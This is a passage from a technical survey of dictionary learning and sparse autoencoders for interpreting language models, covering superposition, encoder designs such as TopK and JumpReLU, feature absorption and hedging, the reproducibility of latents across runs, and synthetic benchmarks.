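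Olshausen later coauthored a paper on word vectors, *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The group usually looked at around 100 words before naming a dictionary entry, and could not identify the meaning of just under 10% of the entries. They also found that adding four times the "female" entry to the vector for "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen", and that adding the same multiple of "vehicle" to "hospital" gave "ambulance". These are selected examples, but they test how an entry changes a vector, which a list of the entry's top words cannot do.

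### One dictionary for twelve layers

In a transformer, a word's vector changes with the sentence and from layer to layer. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned one dictionary, with non-negative codes, for all 12 layers of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) lists this work, SPINE and the 2019 study among the predecessors of the sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on much larger models.

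One dictionary entry responded to the word "left". At BERT's input, the examples that activated it most strongly mixed several meanings, including "left wing" and "left hand". By the fourth layer, they all used "left" as a verb meaning "departed". Yun and colleagues then used this entry's activity alone to predict whether "left" was a verb in a hand-labelled collection of text. The predictions had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. This test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. It shows that the entry's activity distinguishes the verb from other uses of "left", but not that BERT uses the entry to make that distinction.

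The researchers labelled most of the other entries themselves, based on what they thought the strongest examples had in common. They labelled one "male name", although its top examples include a sentence about mushrooms and another about dinosaurs. For ten entries, they counted how many of the 200 strongest examples in a layer fitted their description. One of these entries was described as measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "20 °F (−7 °C)". None of its examples fitted that description in layer 6, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

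They also tested an entry they had labelled "consecutive adjective" by rewriting a sentence from a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The entry's activity was 9.5 for the original, 9.2 with different favourable adjectives, 8.2 with unfavourable ones, and only 6.2 with neutral words such as "smooth" and "electronic". Cutting the list to "thrilling and sometimes downright silly" gave 7.8, more than the longer list of neutral words. The entry seems to respond to opinions as well as to runs of adjectives, though one sentence of each kind is weak evidence.

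## Sparse autoencoders for language models, 2022 to 2024

A set of word vectors works just as well after a rotation, but rotating the neuron activations inside a transformer would change the result. The transformer's layers contain blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Researchers therefore had some reason to hope that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing.

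Few neurons in language models respond to only one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Someone who saw only the Korean examples would give this neuron a plausible name that leaves out everything else it responds to.

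### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that neurons are polysemantic, each contributing to many features, or properties of the input, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They called this arrangement superposition. They assumed that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the network can use these to store the extra features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, but features seldom interfere in this way if most of them are rarely active.

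"Toy Models of Superposition" describes the difficulty of defining a feature exactly. It settles on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

To see whether superposition happens at all, they trained toy networks on artificial data with known features. Each of the *n* features is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features, *x*, into *m* numbers and then tries to restore it:

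*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Training minimises the squared errors, with more weight on the more important features.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension, with *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then *h* = 1 and the network outputs (1, 0), because ReLU sets the −1 to 0. If only the second is active, with the same value, then *h* = −1 and the network outputs (0, 1). If both are active with a value of 1, they cancel out and the network outputs (0, 0).

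Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the two features occur together. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the other. The table gives the average squared error of each choice when the features are independent, equally important and always either 0 or 1.

| Chance that each feature is active | Store one, guess the other | Store both in superposition |
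|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The trained networks changed in the same way. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions, and with 80 features in 20 dimensions, also stored more features as the features became rarer. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

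In the pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its neighbours, so a feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 to each of them. The network learned a slightly negative *b* to remove some of this interference, and longer directions to compensate for what *b* subtracted from the true values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which the nonlinear step suppresses small interference but also shrinks the nonzero values. Soft thresholding in the lasso involves the same trade-off.

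Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy-model results apply to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with superposition but do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with an example. Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each is followed by its own token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict the next token with certainty in that context, but must split its probability among three tokens in the others. Its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training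 therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, which is why a network's own neurons were not interpretable even at an L0 of 1, the sparsest activity possible.

The remaining option was to leave the network unchanged and look for the feature directions after training. Elhage and colleagues called this "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", though a huge one, with perhaps billions of tokens and an unknown number of features.

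### An encoder in place of a solver

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes a code *z* from an activation *x*, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

*z* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*) and *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to

minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ

on average over a large number of activations. It needs no labels. Each entry of *z*, together with its column of *D*, is a latent. SPINE, the 2017 autoencoder for word vectors, had the same general design but different sparsity penalties. As in Olshausen and Field's method, something must stop the columns of *D* from growing while the codes shrink. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, rescaled every column to a length of 1.

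With *D* and *b* fixed, minimizing the loss over *z* for one token is a lasso problem with nonnegative coefficients. The coordinates of *x* − *b* are the outcomes, the columns of *D* are the predictors, and the entries of *z* are the coefficients. For Neuronpedia's million-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, each token requires a separate regression with 2,304 cases and about a million predictors.

A standard lasso solver starts with all coefficients at zero and improves them in repeated steps. With a step size of ½, the first step gives

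*z* = ReLU(*D*ᵀ(*x* − *b*) − λ/2)

The encoder has the same form as a lasso solver's first step, with learned weights in place of *D*ᵀ and a learned *c* in place of −λ/2. Cunningham and colleagues used *D*ᵀ as their encoder weights. If the dictionary entries were perpendicular and of length 1, the solver's first step would give the exact lasso solution. Entries in an overcomplete dictionary must overlap, so a solver takes further steps, which the encoder omits. In those steps, latents that already explain part of the activation reduce the values of latents that overlap with them.

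An encoder that uses *D*ᵀ can fail with the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The code for (1, 1) with the smallest L1 norm uses only the third entry. But the overlap between the input and the first entry is 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the encoder can't switch the first latent off for (1, 1) and leave it on for (1, 0). An encoder with its own weights can do this by using (1, −1) for the first latent.

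The third latent is harder to compute because it should be on for (*a*, *a*) and off for (*a*, 0) and (0, *a*), whatever the strength *a*. To be off for the last two at every strength, it can have no positive weight and no positive bias, but then it is also off for (*a*, *a*). A single weighted sum therefore can't compute this latent, although an iterative solver could.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated part of Bricken and colleagues' work, found that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. The encoder has to detect a feature without picking up its neighbours, while the decoder has to rebuild it. The encoder is a backward model and the decoder a forward model, in the terms Haufe and colleagues used for brain recordings, and the −1 in the example works like a suppressor's weight. The decoder direction shows what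 a latent contributes to an activation.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured part of the error that comes from using an encoder to approximate the best sparse code. They kept the encoder's choice of active latents but solved for the values that gave the best reconstruction, and the reconstructions became noticeably more accurate. Because the choice of latents was fixed, the experiment could not measure how often the encoder had chosen the wrong ones.

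Bricken and colleagues accepted the drawbacks of an autoencoder for two reasons. They wanted to train on eight billion activations, which an autoencoder can handle easily. They also worried that an iterative solver might be "too strong", meaning that it could extract features that the network itself cannot access. An MLP layer, like an encoder, has only one weighted sum and one nonlinear step. Using a similarly limited encoder is a sensible precaution, but it does not ensure that the encoder misses the same features as the network's next layer.

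### From L1 to L0

The L1 penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate its active latents. Suppose a latent's true value is 1, its dictionary entry has length 1, and λ = 0.2. If no other latent is involved, training favours the *z* that minimises

(1 − *z*)² + 0.2*z*

As with soft thresholding in the lasso, the loss is lowest when a latent is λ/2 below its true value. With λ = 0.2, the trained autoencoder gives 0.9 for a true value of 1, 2.9 for 3, and 0.1 for 0.2. Weak latents lose the largest share of their value, and any below 0.1 become zero.

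Gao and colleagues cite Tibshirani's 1996 paper as the first description of shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to pull values toward zero. They confirmed the effect in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty by re-solving for the activation values that best reconstructed the input. These values were on average higher than the encoder's.

Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but leaves more latents active. Statisticians had met the same conflict in the lasso and dealt with it by separating the choice of predictors from the estimation of their coefficients. Designers of autoencoders did much the same in 2024. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey kept the L1 penalty and afterwards fitted a correction factor for each latent. Other designs changed the encoder itself:

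- A gated autoencoder uses one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to decide how strongly. A sparsity penalty can then act on the choice without lowering the values.
- JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero, like hard selection in regression. Because a latent switches on or off abruptly at θ, training has no slope to follow and must use an approximate one.
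- TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, because *k* fixes L0 directly, as the limit on active entries does in K-SVD.

The table applies three of these rules to invented values for four latents on two tokens.

| Values before the rule | L1, shrinkage of 0.5 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | TopK, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
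| 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps the same number of active latents for every token, so it can drop a value of 0.9 from one token and keep a value of 0.3 for another. Gao and colleagues, who favoured TopK, acknowledged that this fixed number is probably not ideal. BatchTopK, a later variant, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

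In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the newer designs all reconstructed activations more accurately than the L1 version for the same number of active latents. TopK did best overall, with gated autoencoders close behind. But a better balance of accuracy and sparsity does not guarantee a more readable dictionary. They point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active latent (an L0 of 1), but would reveal no structure.

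In their tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, no single level of sparsity was best on every measure either. Simple word patterns described each latent better when fewer latents were active. Increasing the number of active latents, up to a point, made it easier to find one that tracked a known property such as sentiment, and switching off one latent then affected fewer of the model's predictions.

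### Known features and small models

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the basic L1 design in a 2022 interim report. They trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features and compared each true feature with the most similar dictionary entry. The autoencoders could recover the features, and Cunningham and colleagues took this as a reason to try the method on real networks.

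Early synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders were easier than the real task. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that these tests typically used dictionaries with about two entries per dimension, whereas practical ones may have 32 to 256. When they raised the ratio to 32 and made some features much rarer than others, three of four recent designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

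Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. That produced far more latents than the researchers could examine by hand, so they adapted a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2023 for neurons. It scores a latent in four steps:

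1. Run the language model on 50,000 fragments of text, each 64 tokens long. Record the latent's activity at every token and convert it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activity, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the numbers, and ask for a description of when the latent is active.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments without their numbers. Five of these have strong activity and five are random. Ask it to predict the activity at every token.
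4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. This is the automated interpretability score.

A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one about 0. Among the first five latents in layer 1, one described as the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. All three descriptions sound reasonable, so a reader could not have told from the wording which one would be predictive.

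On average, the latents scored well above the residual stream's coordinates, random directions and principal components in the early layers. Their advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, they scored about the same as directions from independent component analysis, and in the final layer they scored barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that late latents may be easier to describe by their effect on the next token, information that the method did not give GPT-4.

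Descriptions that are too broad also tend to score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that was active on "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description covering every "stop" scored well. Suppose the ten test fragments, 640 tokens in all, contain five active uses of "stop" and no inactive ones. The broad description then scores 1. If the fragments also contained five inactive uses, it would score about 0.7. Random fragments seldom contain a given word, so the mistake usually goes unnoticed. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with random fragments only, the scores fell considerably, but the latents still did better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

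A score of this kind tests whether a description predicts a latent's activity, not whether the network uses the latent. To test the latter, Cunningham and colleagues gave a larger Pythia model sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then replaced the activity of selected latents with their activity on a version of the sentence that named someone else. Changing a few latents moved the predictions towards those for the other version, and it took fewer changes than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is better evidence for sparsity than the scores are, because it links the benefit to the penalty, but it comes from one narrow task.

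The dictionaries also left out a good deal of information that the model uses. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing among, rose from 25 to 40. They found no natural level of sparsity beyond which additional active latents stopped helping much. Accuracy improved smoothly as more latents became active, which they took as some evidence that the activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

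### Ratings of latents and neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries and focused mainly on one with 4,096. The neurons gave the activations a privileged set of axes, so the natural question was whether the latents were more readable than the neurons.

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the full range of activity, since a polysemantic neuron can look clear from its strongest examples alone. For each latent or neuron, he formed an interpretation and rated how confident he was in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the tokens made more likely to come next. The researchers considered a latent or neuron quite interpretable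 if its ratings totaled more than 8. The median total was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

A generous rubric can't explain a difference this large, but one person, who had helped write the rubric, gave all 412 ratings. The ratings also measure whether an expert could find a convincing interpretation, which doesn't show that the interpretation is useful.

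Automated scoring agreed with Jermyn. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the descriptions and predicted the activity, again on examples from the whole range. In another test, Claude used each description to judge which tokens the latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is a useful independent check because Bricken and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only to rebuild activations, without information about later effects.

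One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the latent was strongly active and 25% of those on which it was barely active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value changed what the model wrote.

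The latent also did not activate on some Arabic text, including the common prefix "al-", which activated another latent. A reader given the label "Arabic script" might reasonably take zero activation to mean that no Arabic was present. Researchers later studied such gaps as "absorption".

Two controls tested whether the latents reflected the network or only the text. In one, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary. Many of its latents responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. In the second, they trained another transformer from a different random start and trained a dictionary on it. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Many latents therefore recurred, though far from all had a close match.

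Replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provided. A dictionary with 131,072 entries preserved 94.5%.

### Millions of latents

In 2024, two groups applied sparse autoencoders to commercial language models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained one for a late layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens.

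Large dictionaries tend to contain many dead latents, which are never active. A dead ReLU latent receives no gradient during training, so it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as a copy of *D*ᵀ and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without such remedies, up to 90% of their latents died.

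| Model | Dictionary entries | Dead | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary had half as many entries as the largest Claude dictionary, but a greater number of its entries were ever active. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers checked the one-layer transformer on 100 million examples and the larger models on 10 million tokens. An entry for a very rare subject could look dead in the smaller sample.

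In all three Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, fewer than one latent in 110,000 was active on an average token. One latent in that dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionary only on text.

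Templeton and colleagues checked this latent and three others by having another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 examples that activated each latent matched its description. The examples with the strongest activations all matched well. They had chosen these four latents because they were straightforward to describe, so the result shows that some latents in a large model are interpretable, but not how many.

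Gao and colleagues also questioned how earlier work had measured what a dictionary captures. Their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on a measure like the one that gave 79% for the one-layer transformer. But that measure's baseline sets the activations to zero, which makes a large model's predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction scores well. As an alternative, they estimated that training a language model to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstructed activations would take about 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

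Gao and colleagues' word-pattern descriptions varied widely in quality. For one GPT-2 latent, 97% of the tokens that the description matched were active, and it matched 56% of all active tokens. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. The researchers also wrote that when they sampled activations at random rather than taking the strongest, a large fraction did not fit a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4.

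## Whether sparse autoencoders find a network's own features, 2024 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder is trained to produce sparse codes and accurate reconstructions. It cannot be trained to find the features the network uses, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers hoped that the sparsest accurate code would consist of the network's own features, but in 2024 they began to describe a common situation in which it does not.

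### Absorption

Suppose a network has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", and stores them as perpendicular vectors *p* and *c*, each of length 1. The second feature is a child of the first, because "short" starts with S. The activation for "sun" is *p*, and the activation for "short" is *p* + *c*.

A dictionary with the entries *p* and *c* needs two active latents to rebuild "short", while a dictionary with the entries *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2, which also has length 1, needs only one. Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly.

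| Dictionary | Code for "sun" | Code for "short" | L0 for "short" | L1 for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Merged entry | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

An encoder can easily compute the merged code. With the weights *p* − *c*, the first latent is 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short". A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but its training also favours the merged entry, which frees one of the *k* active latents to represent something else.

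Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss whenever a child feature occurs only with its parent. In their proof, the merged entry can have a length of 1.41, which reduces the L1 penalty to 1. With entries of length 1, the reduction is smaller, but the merged code still has a lower penalty than the unmerged one.

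They also trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four features, one active in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the autoencoder learned a latent that combined the two, and the common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer one was present.

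Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary slightly, an example with both features at strength 1 activated the parent latent at 0.22 and the merged latent at 1.27. When the parent's strength was 0.75, the parent latent was off. A weaker version of the effect appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

The S example is a real case from Gemma 2 2B. One latent in an early layer looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A second latent responded to "short" in its various spellings. The researchers had found a "starts with S" direction by training a classifier, or probe, on labelled activations. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent was about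 five times as active as the first would normally be, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model for the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent damaged the answer far more than switching off any other latent, and most of that damage disappeared if they first removed the S component from the latent's direction. The model was therefore using the information that the main latent had missed. This is better evidence than a list of the main latent's strongest examples, which would not have included "short".

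They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma 2 2B, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, since by then the network has moved the spelling information to another token. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than ones trained on 500 million.

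Chanin and colleagues mention monitoring latents for signs of deception or bias, but this could miss the cases common enough to have their own latents. No latent in their tests matched the probe at identifying first letters. At low L0, the latents were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true.

### Splitting, hedging and the wrong L0

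Absorption is a harmful form of splitting. Splitting occurs when a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. In one Gemma dictionary, for example, words beginning with L had two latents, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. A reader can find both and combine them. With absorption, the main latent looks complete but misses some words, and inspecting it doesn't show which words are missing or which other latents represent them.

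A dictionary that is too small causes the opposite error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named hedging in 2025. Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent for *p* and *c*, and that 15% of tokens contain *p* alone and 5% contain both. If the latent's entry is exactly *p*, the missing *c* adds an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the entry about 17 degrees towards *c* makes the reconstruction of *p* alone slightly worse but lowers the average error to 0.035. This tilted entry is the best single one, a mixture of roughly 0.96*p* + 0.29*c*. The flu formula that left out age had a similar error.

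Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) assume in *SynthSAEBench* that a language model always has more features than its autoencoder has latents. If so, hedging can affect any real dictionary whose missing features correlate with those it includes.

A wrong L0 setting can have similar effects. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by the same two researchers, tested this on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent. One with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. In a smaller test, lowering the L0 from the correct value of 2 to 1.8 caused mixing. If two features tended to occur together, the latent for each included some of the other, and if they tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount of the other.

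Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real network. Cunningham and colleagues had found no natural level of sparsity at which extra latents stopped helping. An engineer who lowers L0 to make the codes easier to read may therefore make every latent less accurate.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are one proposed remedy. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and add up the losses of several nested dictionaries, each consisting of the first *m* latents:

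minimise Σₘ (‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖² + λ × L1 of the first *m* latents)

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from those latents alone. Versions based on TopK or BatchTopK leave out the L1 term.

Suppose λ is 0.1, the smallest dictionary contains only the S latent, and the next contains both latents. For the word "short", an ordinary autoencoder has a loss of 0.20 with the true code and 0.14 with the merged one, ignoring shrinkage. In the Matryoshka version, the smallest dictionary must also rebuild "short" by itself. With the true code, the S latent is on and the smallest dictionary misses only *c*, which adds a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, for a total loss of 1.30. With the merged code, the S latent is off, which adds a squared error of 2, for a total loss of 2.14. Training therefore now favours the true code.

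The smallest dictionaries are very narrow, however, so training pushes them strongly towards hedging. Tilting the S latent towards *c* would lower their error, as it did for the autoencoder with a single latent. Matryoshka training may therefore replace some absorption with hedging.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If sparse autoencoders found a network's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them between runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

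Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 TopK autoencoders trained on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the runs.

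That is much better than the 30% for Llama, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also compared encoder directions. The autoencoder's design matters too. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | In nearly all runs | In almost no runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
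| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The newer, more accurate sparse autoencoders learn less reproducible dictionaries than those trained with the old L1 penalty. Longer training reduced the number of unstable latents at first, but about 8% remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them and 11% of the stable ones.

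Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same subspace, so the directions could be reproduced as a group but not individually. They tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run and the 20 in only about a quarter of runs, though the autoencoders still recovered much of the plane containing the 20. The researchers say this shows how instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

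A network could usefully store some information in a plane, for example by representing a city's location with two coordinates. Suppose one city lies at (3, 4). A dictionary with an entry for each coordinate needs two active latents to describe that city, with an L1 size of 7. A dictionary with an entry pointing directly at the city needs only one, with an L1 size of 5. The sparsity penalty favours the second description, so a large dictionary might contain hundreds of latents that each respond to one city or a few neighbouring ones, and none for latitude. A reader could name all of them correctly and still not learn that the network uses coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that concepts with several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents, which would make differences between runs unsurprising.

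Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued that latents are not "canonical units", because the latents found vary with dictionary size. Bussmann and others (2024) also divided some latents further by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If those were three perpendicular features of strength 1, three separate latents would have an L1 penalty of 3, compared with 1.73 for a single "Einstein" latent. In a large enough dictionary, the sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for each common combination, even if the network builds that combination from simpler parts.

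Ghosh and colleagues worked out when two runs should agree. Both must pursue the same objective, have enough data, and reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. Theorems on sparse dictionaries guarantee this last condition, called identifiability, only under strict assumptions. In their experiments with Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, yet only 2% of its latents closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Training that ends when reconstruction stops improving will therefore end long before the latents have settled.

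A latent that appears in every run can still be wrong. The training objective rewards absorption regardless of the starting weights, so a "starts with S" latent could easily fail to activate on "short" in all 96 runs. Similarly, the lasso can select the same irrelevant predictor from nearly every half of the data. Detecting such consistent mistakes requires a test with known features or an experiment on the network itself, because repeated training reveals only the choices that vary between runs.

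### Looking for features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0, which researchers don't know for a real network.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found close matches for three of the 3,200. The researchers attributed TopK's success to its fixed number of active latents, which leaves training less room to find an alternative solution.

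In the next experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred, to imitate the uneven frequencies of real latents. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The training objective makes this likely, because features of equal strength contribute to the error being minimized in proportion to how often they are active, and the most common features were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

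In the artificial task, even an autoencoder with a perfect dictionary would often switch on the wrong latents if its encoder simply measured how strongly each true direction overlaps with the activation. The 3,200 directions crowd into 100 dimensions, so if all 20 active features had a strength of 1, about 40 inactive features would have an overlap of 1 or more by chance, compared with about ten of the active ones. TopK's 99.9% shows that an autoencoder can learn the directions anyway, but its codes for individual activations may still have been wrong.

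Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench is a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. It includes correlated features and families of parents and children. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on it. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between true features and their best matches.

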